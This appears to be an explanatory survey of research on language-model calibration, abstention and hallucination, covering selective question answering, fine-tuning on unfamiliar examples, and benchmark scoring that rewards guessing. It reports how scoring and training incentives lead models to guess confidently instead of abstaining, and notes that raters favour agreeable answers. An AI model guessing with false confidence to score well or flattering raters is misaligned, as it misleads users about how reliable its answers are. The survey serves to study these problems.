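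Adding up the probabilities of the options before normalizing them would reveal the problem in this example, but it may not when the options are labeled with letters. A letter is by far the most likely next token after a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", whether or not any option is right, so the four letters can have a total probability of 99%. Adding the option "none of these" gives the model a correct letter to choose when the other options are wrong.

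Further training can also change how well these probabilities match accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on questions with options A to D. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimising NLL, which favours calibrated probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning rewards preferred answers.

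### Early experiments on abstaining

A system that must copy its answer from a given passage also has a closed list of answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and tested it on five other question sets. Every passage contained an answer, so the unfamiliar inputs still had a valid label. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% in four of the other sets, and 18% in the fifth.

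BERT was less confident on the other sets than on SQuAD, but not by enough to match its lower accuracy. When it was 60% confident, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other sets. A system that uses one confidence threshold for all questions therefore answers too many unfamiliar ones.

Kamath and colleagues trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the answer and the passage. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a second dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset. The table shows the share of questions each system could answer while maintaining a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 choices of the second and third datasets.

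| System | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's confidence, after also training BERT on the other set | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A perfect novelty detector would answer only the SQuAD questions, which make up half of the mixture, with 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than using BERT's confidence and worse than using the calibrator.

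The calibrator was much less useful when a question had no correct answer. A later version of SQuAD adds ordinary-looking questions that the passage doesn't answer. When Kamath and colleagues used a confidence threshold to identify these questions, the system scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response.

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, studied inputs from missing classes. They removed classes from four text datasets, which covered question types, news topics, emotions in tweets, and relations between people or organisations. They prompted GPT-3 to suggest further class names, deleted the removed classes from its suggestions, and used a smaller model to write 100,000 examples of the rest. They then trained BERT with the usual loss plus a penalty for each pair of a generated example and a real one:

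max(0, confidence on the generated example − confidence on the real example).

The penalty is zero once the generated example has the lower confidence, whereas outlier exposure keeps pushing the example's probabilities towards uniform. On average, the method raised the AUROC for detecting the missing classes from 0.711 to 0.794. Accuracy averaged over all coverage levels, with every answer to a new-class input counted as wrong, rose from 89.3% to 92.3%. Accuracy on the known classes fell by less than 0.2 points.

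Outlier exposure with the same generated examples cut accuracy on question types from 96.6% to 71.3%. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of the generated news examples, about half belonged to known classes, so the training lowered confidence on inputs that BERT should have labelled. Accuracy fell most on question types because that dataset had only 2,800 real training examples. Their own method failed on the relations dataset, where it raised the AUROC only from 0.463 to 0.509, about the same as guessing.

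### What unfamiliar training examples teach

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of example questions and answers. Some of these questions need facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the model can't learn to answer such questions in general, but can reduce its loss by learning one "blind guess" that suits them all. It then gives the same kind of answer to later unfamiliar questions. This guess depends only on the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning set, whereas ordinary networks drift towards the label frequencies of the whole training set.

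They tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they measured how badly the pretrained model answered it after seeing a few solved examples. They then fine-tuned copies of the model that differed only in the answers attached to unfamiliar examples.

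| Test | Answers attached to unfamiliar training examples | Output on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | Close to 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | Only B and C, equally often | Close to 50% for B and 50% for C |
| TriviaQA | The correct answers | Mostly wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |

The second row shows how fine-tuning can create false confidence. If the correct letters are spread evenly across the test, a model that gives B and C 50% each is right 25% of the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

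In another TriviaQA experiment, Kang and colleagues attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to examples chosen without regard to familiarity. The model then said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Refusals in the training data are therefore useful only if they are attached to questions unfamiliar to the model.

Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 and abstained when abstaining earned 0.

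The same problem affects reward models, which developers train to score answers when checking each one by hand would cost too much. A reward model whose training data paired unfamiliar questions only with true answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, true or not. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on Llama 2's own answers, which are mostly wrong where Llama 2 lacks the facts. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of true facts in generated biographies to 64%, compared with 53% with an ordinary reward model and 47% without reinforcement learning.

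### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both pretraining and later training. In pretraining, a model can't predict a birthday that appears nowhere in its data. At best, it can give each date a probability of about 1/365, so a date sampled this way is almost always wrong. The probabilities are reasonable, but the model's sentence gives one date with no sign of doubt. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

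Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. In the 2025 paper, nine of the ten popular tests examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading instructions suggest that a fair answer containing false statements could score higher than "I don't know".

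Kalai and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and a blind guess among four options has an expected score of 0.25 − 2.25 = −2. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust how readily it answers.

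The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the argument on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. In a second run, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores when the questions did not mention any penalty.

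| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 | Accuracy, with consistency check | Score with a penalty of 1, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The consistency check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty. The penalty also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but left about a third of the questions unanswered, and with a penalty it ranked above GPT-5 and Grok 4.

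The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful precaution look harmful. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that tests encourage guessing but don't directly cause false answers.

Other proposed causes of false answers would remain even if scoring changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid false answers on every input, and notes that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that such training can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues reply to the first point that a system can avoid false answers by looking up answers to a fixed set of questions and saying "I don't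 know" to all others. Such a system is possible but would be far less useful than a language model.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has a practical limit too. Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model that does well with stated penalties may still guess when a prompt mentions none. Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

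For multiple-choice tests, a proper scoring rule applied to the probabilities of the options avoids the need to choose a penalty.

### Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

Recent tests measure confidence in several ways, and most find that it remains too high on difficult or unusual questions. The Nature experiment measures it by whether a model chooses to answer. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 for wrong answers, the models abstained more often, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a model should attempt only the questions it considers itself more than 75% likely to get right, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of its attempted answers were right.

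*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence, but two models did better than the human tester.

Even a fairly accurate model can score worse than random guessing if it is overconfident. Suppose each question has four options and the score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A random guesser that always states 25% confidence scores 0.19. A model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence scores 0.27.

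Token probabilities also become less reliable when the test questions differ from those used for calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on mathematics questions in some languages and tested them in others. The expected calibration error was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's method.

However, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that translating questions into Marathi changed the calibration of GPT-5.4 and other models only modestly. The models' average confidence in false factual answers was 0.84 before they reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards, which is still far too high. These averages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how common such errors are.

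The worst result comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), which used much harder biomedical questions. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5). Temperature scaling can't fix this, and the best a system can do is report its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

Training a model to report its confidence helps somewhat. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to give calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though errors remained. The models answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the calibration figures for that benchmark depend on very few correct answers.

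None of these results directly measures how confidence responds to novelty. A harder question or one in another language may still resemble the training data, which the developers of leading models usually don't disclose. A model may even have trained on the test itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording test questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The models were probably more familiar with the original wording than with the subjects.

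Private questions such as those in ConfidenceBench prevent a model from memorising the exact test, but the model's training data may still cover the same facts. Kang and colleagues' measure needs no access to the training data because it uses the pretrained model's errors, but this means it can't distinguish a question on an unfamiliar subject from a hard question on a familiar one, such as a long calculation.
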